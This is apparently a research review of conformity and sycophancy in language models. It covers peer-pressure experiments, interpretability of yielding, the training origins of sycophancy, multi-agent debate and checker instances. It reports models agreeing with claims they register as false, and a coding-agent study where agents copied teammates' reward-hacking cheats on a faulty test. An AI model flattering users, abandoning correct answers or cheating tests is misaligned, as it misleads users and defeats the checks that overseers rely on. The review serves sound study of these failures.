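Group membership also affected people's conformity in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990). According to Soffer and colleagues, participants conformed in 58 per cent of cases when the wrong majority belonged to their own group and in 8 per cent when it belonged to another, compared with 32 per cent when groups played no role. The models' average moved in the same directions but by much less. Soffer and colleagues also give 32 per cent as the rate for Asch's original experiment, so that figure may not come from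 a control group in the same study, but this does not affect the gap between 58 and 8 per cent.

Part of that gap may be normative influence, because people who answer in front of their own group may also want its approval.

### Are the models weighing the evidence correctly?

The colour labels are the clearest evidence that the models weighed their peers incorrectly. Belonging to Group Blue makes a peer neither more accurate nor more independent, so the models should have followed both groups equally often, but they followed their own group almost four times as often as the other. Assigning the models to Group Green instead changed the rates by less than a point, so they were not simply responding to the colour blue.

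The gap between families is also hard to justify. In the calculation above, another model's opposition deserves the same weight as that of copies when both are equally accurate. GPT models are probably at least as accurate as most of the models in the experiment, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, so they deserved at least as much weight as peers from the same family. This is somewhat uncertain because "GPT" covers models of very different quality, but that doesn't seem enough to explain why the name should have reduced conformity to about half the unlabelled rate.

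In a further experiment, Soffer and colleagues kept the description of the peers the same and varied whether the prompt said the model itself had a safety credential, such as an external audit. When the peers lacked the credential, models followed them in 11.8 per cent of trials if the prompt said the model lacked it too, but in only 2.9 per cent if it said the model had it. When the peers had the credential, the rates were 18.9 per cent for a model without it and 23.5 per cent for a model with it. A safety audit might reasonably make a peer seem more honest, but it is very little evidence of whether the peer or the model is better at the kinds of question asked, such as school science and logic puzzles.

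The majority was always wrong in these experiments, so distrust of outsiders improved the models' answers. The same distrust would presumably make them reject good corrections from outsiders, but the experiments did not test this. The group differences mostly faded when the models reasoned before answering, though small effects of the colour labels remained.

The overall rate of 13.3 per cent is harder to judge than the differences between labels. Working alone, the models answered roughly two thirds of the questions on a typical task correctly. If seven genuine peers of similar accuracy agree on a different answer, an instance should usually adopt it, even if the peers' errors are fairly strongly correlated. The instance cannot detect that the experimenters kept only the questions it got right, or that they made every peer wrong. Such an experiment therefore counts some reasonable deference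 as failure, so its results do not show that models defer too much in general.

### Text labelled as the instance's own

Models also give a response extra weight because the prompt says they wrote it. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two copies' responses, the "own" label multiplied an instance's odds of choosing that response's answer by 2.1 in Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 in Gemma-4-E4B.

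Both responses came from the same weights and the same question, and differed only because the model chose its words partly at random. The label was therefore no evidence of which was right, and the correct factor was 1. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the label alone would have raised the probability of choosing the "own" answer from 50 per cent to between 68 and 79 per cent. The instance has only the text in its context and cannot recall writing either response, so a developer who mislabels a message can accidentally give that message this advantage.

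An instance that did not know the other agents were copies could reasonably give its own answer some preference. If it is right 80 per cent of the time and a peer is right 65 per cent of the time, it should favour its own answer by a factor of about 2.1. Gemma's factor of 3.7 would be justified only if the peer were right just 52 per cent of the time, little better than guessing between two options.

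## What happens inside a model when it yields?

When an instance switches to its peers' answer, it usually writes out its reasons. Those reasons may have led it to the new answer, or it may have settled on the answer while reading its peers' replies and then written a justification. The reply can look the same either way, so researchers interrupt the model partway through its reply or examine the calculations behind it to tell which happened. Outsiders can examine those calculations only in open-weight models. Most of the models in these studies have between 7 and 10 billion parameters.

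### Stopping the model before it reasons

Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's replies and answer again. When a copy changed its answer, they removed the reasoning from its new reply and forced it to answer immediately after reading. The table shows how often this forced answer matched the new answer the copy had originally written. The last column covers copies that changed their answers while reconsidering alone.

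| Model | Changes after reading peers | Changes after reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two thirds of cases, the new answer was already the model's first choice before it began writing its reasoning. In the rest, the change emerged only as the model wrote. The contrast with the no-peer control was weakest in Llama. Among questions where the answer changed in both conditions, Llama settled on its answer earlier after reading peers in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent for Qwen and 86 per cent for Gemma.

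The control makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it should, because a copy that has read its peers can usually just repeat the new answer, while a copy working alone may have to find it by reasoning. Settling early also doesn't prove that the later reasoning served no purpose, since it might have turned up an objection. Copies that kept their old answer gave it immediately in 97 to 99 per cent of cases, which suggests that they seldom leaned towards a peer's answer and then returned to their own through reasoning. But many of them presumably had peers who agreed with them.

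Two further checks on Qwen replaced the missing reasoning with other text. Repeating a neutral sentence about working carefully preserved the gap between the conditions, at 47 percentage points. Inserting the model's reasoning about a different question reduced the gap from 43 points to 4.6. Batra and colleagues conclude that text which only looks like reasoning does not preserve the effect. But two thirds of the narrowing came from the control, in which copies worked alone and the rate rose from 22.3 to 48.0 per cent. The rate after reading peers fell only from 65.4 to 52.6 per cent. Irrelevant reasoning therefore weakened the peers' early influence by less than the change in the gap implies. Its main effect was to make copies working alone quicker to leave their old answers, and the reason is not clear from the experiment.

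A peer's reasoning can affect a model's answer even when the model's own reasoning does not. The peer's reasoning accounted for 69 per cent of a message's effect in Qwen, as already reported, 60 per cent in Gemma, and between 66 and 70 per cent in all three models on questions about values. These shares are approximate because the effects of a peer's answer and its reasoning do not simply add up. Together, the two had more effect than the sum of their separate effects in Llama, and less in Gemma. Models are thus open to persuasion, in that arguments move them more than bare answers do, but much of the change happens while they read the message.

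### How the message reaches the answer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the model's internal state, a long list of numbers kept for each position in the text. The *attention* part of a layer brings in information from earlier positions. Another part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts.

Batra and colleagues stopped every later position from attending to the disagreeing peers' messages and measured how much of the messages' effect disappeared. The block removed 132 per cent of the effect in Llama, 117 per cent in Gemma and 80 per cent in Qwen. A figure above 100 means that blocking the messages moved the answer further than replacing them with neutral text did, and Batra and colleagues count such figures as removal of the whole effect.

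Llama and Gemma have essentially no way to move information between positions except attention, so their results are close to what their design guarantees. Qwen uses ordinary attention in only 8 of its 32 layers. The other 24 carry earlier text forward in a running summary that the block does not affect, which probably explains the remaining fifth.

Blocking the peers' messages only at the final position, where the answer appears, removed just 20 to 30 per cent of their effect. Most of the influence entered at positions between the messages and the answer and reached the answer from there. In Qwen and Gemma, blocking a stretch of the instance's own earlier reply instead made the peers 14 and 20 per cent more influential, respectively. This fits the earlier finding that an instance's previous answer helps it resist peer influence.

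### Finding the layers where the answer changes

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) traced when peer influence reaches the final position of the prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy, all of which it could answer correctly with more than 80 per cent probability. The prompt presented persuasive arguments written by three other models for the same wrong option, stated that all three agreed, and ended with the opening words of an answer, so that the next word had to be a letter.

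Their main method, *activation patching*, runs the model twice, once without peers and once with them. In one example, the question is what Kant considered good without qualification. Llama correctly chooses "a good will" on its own but switches when three peers argue for "right action". The experimenter copies the internal state at one layer of the first run into the same layer of the second, then lets the second run continue. If the correct answer returns, the peers' influence had already reached the final position by that layer, and later layers do not reintroduce it. If the answer stays wrong, later layers are still adding that influence.

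On average, the peers lowered the probability of the correct answer by 76 percentage points. The table shows the amount of this loss that patching reversed.

| Layer patched, out of 32 | Share of the lost probability restored |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | None detectable |
| 14 | 38% |
| 16 | 87% |
| 18 or later | 97% |

The influence therefore arrives between about layers 14 and 18. Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same window in Mistral-7B, and in Llama on science and computing questions. When they patched the parts of each layer separately, patching attention produced the restoration, while patching the MLPs made no detectable difference. This is evidence that the peers changed what information reached the answer rather than which facts the model retrieved at this stage.

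Attention in each layer of a model is split into units called heads. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) identifies a few heads that copy whichever option they attend to into the final choice. Persuasive text makes these heads attend to a different option. If arguments from peers have the same effect, they can change a model's answer without these heads solving the problem again.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also studied how the pressure changes the model's internal state, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the state into many simpler components called *features*. Each feature tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. At layer 19, they took the hundred features that had changed most and restored their normal values, which lowered the probability of the peers' wrong answer by 21.9 points. Restoring only the features that the peers had weakened lowered it by 15.6 points, while restoring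 only those they had strengthened lowered it by 2.3. They conclude that pressure mainly suppresses features of correct reasoning and does not switch on a separate mechanism for agreeing.

The evidence that the features are suppressed is better than the evidence that they represent correct reasoning. Most of the weakened features normally respond to humanities questions, and some track the subject or the answer letter. Resetting all hundred features raised the probability of the correct answer by only 3.5 points, with most of the freed probability going to the other wrong options. If they represented correct reasoning, resetting them should have helped the correct answer more. The test also covered only 50 questions.

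### The same argument in a different channel

Chat models receive text in marked turns, which separate a user's messages from the model's own earlier replies. Kumarappan and Mujoo put the peers' arguments in one or the other. Llama yielded on 75.75 per cent of questions when the arguments came in a user message and on 97.75 per cent when they appeared as its own earlier output. The rate was about the same, at 98 per cent, when they were presented as the result of a software tool. The three other models they tested also yielded more to text in their own turns, though their overall rates varied widely.

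| Model | Arguments in a user message | Arguments in the model's own earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 43.2% |

These rates are based on the model's internal state at layer 25, not its written answers. A question counts as a yield if that state is closer to the model's typical state for the wrong answer than to its typical state for the right one. The forced opening inflates the rates. With four unanimous peers in a user message, Llama yielded on 80 per cent of questions with the opening and 68 per cent without it. The second figure fell to 49 per cent when Kumarappan and Mujoo calibrated the measure on more questions. The comparison between channels is more reliable than any single rate.

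The channel also affected how much argument quality mattered. When the peers gave deliberately feeble, almost nonsensical reasons, yielding fell from 75.75 to 30.25 per cent in a user message but only from 97.75 to 93 per cent in the model's own turns. But a single correct dissenter greatly reduced yielding in every channel.

The arguments kept labels such as "Gemma-2-9B" even in Llama's own turns, so the prompt was inconsistent about who had written them. Batra and colleagues tested the effect of authorship more cleanly by swapping the "own" and "peer" labels, and their results suggest the same conclusion.

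### Where the tendency comes from

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a vast body of text produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning then uses example conversations to teach it to reply like an assistant. Finally, preference training teaches it to give replies that people, or a system trained on people's ratings, prefer. One widely held view is that sycophancy comes from this last stage, because people tend to rate agreement highly and training on their approval teaches models to agree.

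Kumarappan and Mujoo tested whether models yield because of training on approval by comparing base and chat versions of four models under three kinds of peer pressure. They used only questions that both versions answered correctly alone. The base models yielded at least as often as the chat versions in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the clearest case, arguments placed in Qwen's own turns swayed the base model on 92 per cent of questions and the chat version on 38 per cent. Since the base models yielded without training on approval, that training cannot be necessary for yielding.

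Gupta, Zhang and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026). They added misleading cues to questions, such as a user's wrong guess, and found that four of five base models abandoned correct answers less than 4 per cent as often as their chat versions did.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, three members of the same team (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) later reported a problem with this kind of comparison. Most base models can barely answer questions laid out as a chat, so they have few correct answers to abandon. When the questions were in plain text, which both versions can handle, base models often followed the cues. Later training reduced this in four of six models and increased it in one.

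The same paper shows that ordinary assistant training can bring the tendency into chats. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 general examples, none containing a misleading cue, made it follow such cues in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of code had nearly the same effect. The training seems to have extended an existing tendency to a new format.

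Counting changed answers can also hide how much a claim influenced a model. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the strength of a claim from the firmness of the original answer. If *a* is the model's own answer and *x* the suggested one, they define

lead = log p(a) − log p(x)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim.

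The model can switch to *x* only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a claim influences two models equally, with a push of 1.5 on each. A model that favours its own answer by 3 to 1 has a lead of 1.1 and will switch, while one that favours it by 9 to 1 has a lead of 2.2 and will not.

Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of 2 to 20, usually with little gain in accuracy. This may partly explain why Kumarappan and Mujoo's base models yielded more. Both the base and post-trained models had to give the correct answer a probability above 80 per cent, but a model at 81 per cent is much easier to sway than one at 99 per cent.

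Yao and colleagues found that two behaviours often grouped together as sycophancy have different origins. Every base model already moved towards a claim in its prompt and gave more weight to some sources than others, and later training hardly changed how it ranked them. Mentioning B as an option, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B, which fits Hu and Qu's results with unattributed repetition.

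When a user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, while released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly. In one of the two model families with public intermediate versions, the tendency to give up correct answers was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it. In the other, it increased at every stage of training.

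Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, also found that preference training played a limited role. They ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models at different stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

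Later training can nevertheless strengthen the effect without rewarding human approval. Gupta and colleagues found that misleading cues had more influence in 12 of 13 tests after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions of the model from before and after this stage transferred 61 to 73 per cent of the difference in influence. These layers overlap with those Kumarappan and Mujoo identified.

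Human approval therefore explains only part of why models yield. Pretraining inclines models to follow claims in the context, and later stages can strengthen or weaken that tendency or add a habit of backing down. Except for Kumarappan and Mujoo's, these studies used cues or a user's claims rather than a panel of peers. If their findings carry over to such panels, a fresh instance that reads its peers' answers before giving its own would mainly show the tendency from pretraining, while an instance asked to defend an earlier answer would also show the habit of backing down.

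### Does the model register the error?

When a model agrees with a false claim, it may have failed to detect the error, or it may have some internal sign of the error and agree anyway. Pandey (2026) argues for the second possibility in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. "Know" here means only that a measurable signal separates true claims from false ones.

Pandey ranked the attention heads in 12 open-weight models (1.5 to 72 billion parameters) by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then ranked them again by how differently they responded to users' correct and mistaken opinions about other trivia questions. Between 40 and 87 per cent of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with users' false beliefs from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed,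 from 69 to 70 per cent. These heads therefore help keep the model from agreeing with mistaken users, but it can judge isolated statements without them.

Training that reduces sycophancy seems to leave this mechanism in place. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B agreed with false claims in 3.5 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same base model. But the overlap between the two rankings fell only from 57 to 51 of the top 72 heads. Pandey also found an overlap, though a smaller one, in a base model, which is further evidence that the mechanism predates assistant training.

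The results only partly support the title. The rankings average over all the prompts with mistaken opinions, including those where the model held firm, and Gemma-2-2B held firm 72 per cent of the time. They show that models generally distinguish false claims from true ones, but not that the signal separating the two was present when a model gave in. The experiments also involved only one user and one exchange. An instance facing six peers who agree might lose the signal altogether, or might never have had it if the question was hard.

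### What small models cannot show about frontier models

The mechanism may be less concentrated in larger models. Pandey found that silencing the shared heads made Mistral-7B more sycophantic but had no such clear effect at 70 billion parameters, probably because other heads could serve the same function. Frontier models may likewise have no counterpart to the narrow band of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and they may move information between positions in other ways, as Qwen3.5-9B does.

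Frontier models also often reason at length before answering, whereas in most of these experiments the model gave a single-letter answer with no reasoning. Batra and colleagues did let their models reason, but a small model justifying an answer it has already chosen is weak evidence that a much more capable model does the same. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning before answering halved conformity even in older open-weight models, so written reasoning can sometimes change the outcome.

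Behavioural tests cannot show which internal process makes a model yield. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* measured how far peers shift the answers of six frontier models, but the same shift could come from redirected attention, suppressed features or a sensible response to evidence. The behaviour of a base model from one family also cannot show where a frontier model's tendency to yield came from. Yielding ranged from 8 to 87 per cent even among the four small models that read the same arguments in a user message.

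## Is a panel of copies more accurate after it deliberates?

After deliberating, a panel of copies is usually slightly more accurate than a simple vote on its members' first answers, but copies that reconsider alone often improve about as much. The experiments described so far mostly tracked single instances, whereas a developer who runs a panel needs one answer from the whole group. When one copy changes its answer, the group's answer changes only if a different answer then wins the vote.

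### The debate procedure

Researchers call the standard method *multi-agent debate*, although the copies do not have to take opposing sides. It works as follows:

1. Several copies answer the same question independently.
2. A program shows each copy the other copies' answers and reasoning, usually together with its own earlier reply.
3. Each copy answers again.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.
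5. The most common final answer becomes the panel's answer.

The procedure goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). In one of its examples, two copies have to calculate the number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly answered 595, while the other made an algebra mistake and answered 225. After reading both solutions, the second copy worked out the right number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds, which gave 560. In the next round it answered 595, writing only that it agreed with the other copy. The exchange corrected a real mistake, but the second copy may have simply deferred in the last step.

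Du and colleagues mainly used three copies of an early ChatGPT model and two rounds of debate. On arithmetic problems, one copy was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a majority vote without discussion 69.0 per cent, and a debate 81.8 per cent. On school mathematics, one copy scored 77.0 per cent, the vote 81.0 per cent and the debate 85.0 per cent, but the margins of error for the vote and the debate overlapped. Du and colleagues also noticed that the copies were rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

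### How much the first vote explains

A debate could improve accuracy both by providing several answers to choose from and by letting the copies discuss them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated these effects by comparing debates among five copies with a vote on the copies' first answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Model | One copy | Vote on five first answers | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds |
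|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

The vote alone beat the debates, and longer debates did worse. For Qwen, however, the gap between the vote and the two-round debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 per cent of the time and the debate 76 per cent. On the other six benchmarks, the two averages differ by 0.2 points.

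Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why discussion might not help. In their model, a copy gives each possible answer a weight, and its probability of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total. Each answer it reads adds 1 to that answer's weight. Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each is right 60 per cent of the time. Each copy then reads all five answers, including its own, of which three are right and two are wrong on average. Its weights become 6 and 4 on average, so it is still right 60 per cent of the time. The copy's probability of being right is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected value stays the same from one step to the next.

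Under this model, discussion can remove the advantage of voting. If five independent copies are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time. If discussion made the copies unanimous without making each copy more accurate, the panel would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

The model assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one with the same support. Hao and colleagues' copies of GPT-4o, however, moved towards right answers somewhat more readily than towards wrong ones when support was equal. Real debates can therefore do better than the model predicts, but only if the right answer is persuasive enough to change the vote.

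### Collapses and corrections

A small change in accuracy can hide many changes in the panel's answers. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) therefore separately counted *collapses*, in which a majority that starts out right ends up wrong, and *corrections*, in which a majority that starts out wrong ends up right. In each panel, three copies answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and then had three rounds to revise their answers.

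The table shows the results for one panel of the Chinese model GLM-4.6 on 200 questions.

| | Majority right at the end | Majority wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right at the start | 146 | 6 collapses | 152 |
| Majority wrong at the start | 5 corrections | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell from 152 right answers (76.0 per cent) to 151 (75.5 per cent). The change equals corrections minus collapses, divided by the number of questions:

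(5 − 6) / 200 = −0.5 percentage points.

Accuracy fell only slightly after the debate, although the majority answer changed between right and wrong on 11 questions. The panel lost 3.9 per cent of its right majorities and corrected 10.4 per cent of its wrong ones. Accuracy fell despite the higher correction rate because the panel had started with about three times as many right majorities as wrong ones.

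In the main set of 6,925 debates, Li and colleagues recorded 253 collapses, 149 of which began in the first round of discussion. All but two came from four small open-weight models. The same four models made 804 corrections, which raised their accuracy by about 8.5 points over the first vote. They had initially answered only about half of the questions correctly, so they had many errors to correct. The study had no control without peers, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the peers.

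More accurate models generally collapsed less often. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini each collapsed once in 200 debates. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception. Its panels started with a correct majority on 82.2 per cent of questions but lost 11.2 per cent of those majorities.

### Why equal rates of revision can have different results

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers during debate at almost the same rate (0.71 and 0.73), but Sonnet's panels lost 2.15 per cent of their correct majorities, while Llama's lost 8.46 per cent.

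A revision rate includes every change of answer, even changes from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. Only a change from right to wrong can overturn a correct majority. Even then, the other two copies may still form a correct majority, and the change may be reversed in a later round.

Separate tests suggest that the two models differ mainly in how readily they give up right answers. When Li and colleagues challenged single instances with counterarguments, Llama abandoned 76.1 per cent of its right answers and Sonnet 38.7 per cent. The models corrected their wrong answers at similar rates, 13.0 and 16.2 per cent.

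The fourfold difference is imprecise, however. Llama's correct majorities collapsed in 86 of 1,016 cases, but Sonnet's collapsed in only 2 of 93, so Sonnet's true collapse rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 7.5 per cent.

### Debate compared with private revision

For a panel, the no-peer control is private revision, in which the copies reconsider alone as many times as the debaters do and then vote. Li and colleagues found that debate was better than private revision, Hao and colleagues found no difference, and Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate was worse.

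| Study | Copies per panel | Revisions | Accuracy of debate minus private revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, split panels count as wrong | 3 | 3 | +1.4 to +4.8 points |
| Li and colleagues, split panels get partial credit | 3 | 3 | −0.4 to +1.6 points |
| Hao and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 0.0 points |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | 10 | 2 | −27.6 to −1.7 points |

Much of the advantage that Li and colleagues found for debate over private revision comes from how split panels were scored. Their figures come from a follow-up experiment with 12 combinations of model and question set, in which both methods started from the same first answers. Three copies choosing among as many as ten options can easily give three different answers, and they stayed split more often when they revised alone than when they read one another's answers. If a split panel counts as wrong, agreeing on any answer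 can only raise its score. When Li and colleagues instead gave split panels the score they would earn on average by picking one of their tied answers at random, most of debate's lead disappeared. This second method is fairer for a panel that must always give an answer, because the panel can easily break a tie at random.

On 1,324 hard mathematics problems, debate raised the accuracy of panels of R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 78.3 to 81.4 per cent, even though 72 panels lost a right majority and only 22 corrected a wrong one. The gain came from 207 split panels that had started without a clear answer, about 90 of which ended up right.

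Hao and colleagues' five copies of GPT-4o agreed from the start on most of the 4,900 questions, so they had few disagreements to resolve. Their vote was right on 76.22 per cent of questions at first and on 77.35 per cent after one revision, whether the copies had reconsidered privately or had debated by reading one another's answers and reasoning. Debate and private revision each produced a correct vote on 107 questions that the other got wrong, but debate used 57 per cent more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

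On the disputed questions, individual copies reached 45.9 per cent accuracy after reading their peers' reasoning, 3.7 points higher than after reconsidering alone. Hao and colleagues found that this improvement did not carry over to the panel's vote. This can happen, for example, when a copy joins a majority that is already right, which raises the copies' average accuracy but leaves the panel's answer unchanged.

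### Why debate did so badly in one study

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and on a selection of difficult MMLU questions. Besides debate and private revision, they included a control in which the copies read solutions to unrelated problems.

| Questions and model | One copy, one attempt | Debate | Private revision | Unrelated solutions |
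|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Private revision was more accurate than debate in every row, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Ministral did worst on GSM-Hard, where its copies abandoned 70 per cent of their right answers after reading their peers' responses. At least one copy gave the right answer on 53.0 per cent of these problems, but the panel chose it on only 20.7 per cent.

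The design probably put debate at a disadvantage. The program cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so an argument could stop before its decisive step. It also listed the peers who claimed the most confidence first. On GSM-Hard, the copies' own replies could not exceed 350 tokens. This limit may have cut off many first attempts, which would explain why private revision more than doubled Qwen's accuracy. Li and colleagues' copies gained much less from private revision.

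Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute part of the loss to the voting rule. They infer that the vote must have cancelled out an improvement in individual answers, because Qwen's copies corrected 18.9 per cent of their wrong answers on the hard MMLU questions and abandoned only 12.9 per cent of their right ones. But if about 60 per cent of the copies' answers were initially right, these rates imply almost equal numbers of corrections and new errors, so there was little individual improvement for the vote to cancel out.

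The results also depend on the model. Batra and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B became less accurate when its copies revised their answers alone, so debate looked good by comparison. For the study's two other models, the difference between debate and private revision was inconclusive.

### The same budget spent on more votes

A developer could also use the computation a debate requires to generate more independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three-round debates among three copies with a vote on nine independent answers, which requires the same number of replies. Across 23 small models, debate beat a single copy by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tasks but had no advantage over the vote. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) instead gave both methods the same number of tokens, and their scores were within 0.7 points of each other at six token limits.

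Debate helps more when the panel's members are different models. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed panels overturned 63.7 per cent of their initial majorities that were wrong, compared with 42.9 per cent for panels of copies. We would expect this difference if copies tend to share errors and so miss them in one another's work.

### More agreement, including on wrong answers

Debate makes the copies agree more, even where it barely changes their accuracy. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, three copies debated for three rounds. The final vote was 1.2 points more accurate than the first for both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and 0.5 points more accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, a gain that could be due to chance. The share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 points higher for Qwen after debate than when the copies revised their answers privately, 3.6 points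 higher for Gemma and 7.4 points higher for Llama.

Most of this agreement came from copies joining the existing majority. When a panel started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases. This helps explain why the vote changes so little. If the dissenting copy always joined the other two, the panel would give the same answers as before.

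In longer debates, between 94 and 99 per cent of the panels that had initially disagreed were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36 per cent of those whose members had reconsidered alone. By the formula for the effective number of independent votes, the three debaters were then equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, close to the minimum of one.

A wrong answer is more misleading when the copies vote for it three to zero than when they vote two to one, though the result is equally inaccurate. A user who sees a split vote has reason to look more closely at the question, but debate often removes the split without correcting the error. A developer who runs a debate can keep a record of the split by saving the copies' first answers, which are also better evidence than the final vote of how far the copies agreed independently.

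### Larger groups and copied conduct

In larger groups, conformity can preserve a position that the members would not otherwise have chosen. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 copies choosing between two opinions. At each step, one copy, with no memory of its earlier choice, read the others' opinions and stated its own. Its probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]), where *m* is that opinion's lead as a share of the group, β is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's own preference. If β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, a copy chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 6 per cent of the time when nine tenths of the group prefer the other. Groups of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly divided consistently came to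 favour classifying gender by self-identification over classifying it by biological sex. When nine tenths of the group started out favouring biological sex, nearly all groups kept that position. The effect depends on the question, as the same model always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels, whatever the starting point. It may also depend on the copies' lack of memory. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied small committees whose members could see the earlier discussion, and found that members ended with their original opinion in more than 90 per cent of comparisons.

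Agents can also copy what their peers do. A peer's answer is at least some evidence of what is true, but a peer who breaks a clear rule does not make the rule less clear. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and forbade them to write code that cheated the test. Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, and 94 per cent did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The teammate's code may have acted partly as permission, because fewer agents copied it when the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance (68 instead of 96 per cent). It also gave agents a working method, which may be why 34 per cent cheated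 even after a reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy its teammates, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

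## Can a checker instance resist a worker's assertive output?

Most checkers resist only partly. When the worker adds a supporting explanation, they accept more wrong outputs but also more right ones, though a few models hardly change their verdicts. The *worker* is the instance that produces an answer, a summary or some code, and the *checker* is a separate instance that accepts or rejects it. Papers usually call the checker a judge or a verifier.

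### How review differs from an Asch trial

Suppose a worker answers the prime-number question with 57 and explains that 57 is odd, does not end in 5, and is not divisible by 7 or 11. These reasons are all true, but the worker never tried dividing by 3. The checker reads the question, the answer and the explanation, then must accept or reject the answer.

A checker faces a single source with a finished argument, unlike Asch's subjects, who faced several people who named a line and gave no reasons. The findings about majority size, unanimity and dissenters therefore don't apply to it. The research on single partners does apply, including the finding that reasons can influence a model more than an answer alone. The research on copies of the same model also applies, because developers often use one model for both roles, and copies tend to make the same mistakes.

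The checker often has not worked on the question, so it has no earlier answer to return to. This probably makes some models easier to sway. In Laustsen and colleagues' experiment, deleting Qwen-72B's earlier answer had that effect. Researchers also cannot count harmful revisions when the checker has no first answer, but they can compare its verdicts on the same output with and without the worker's explanation.

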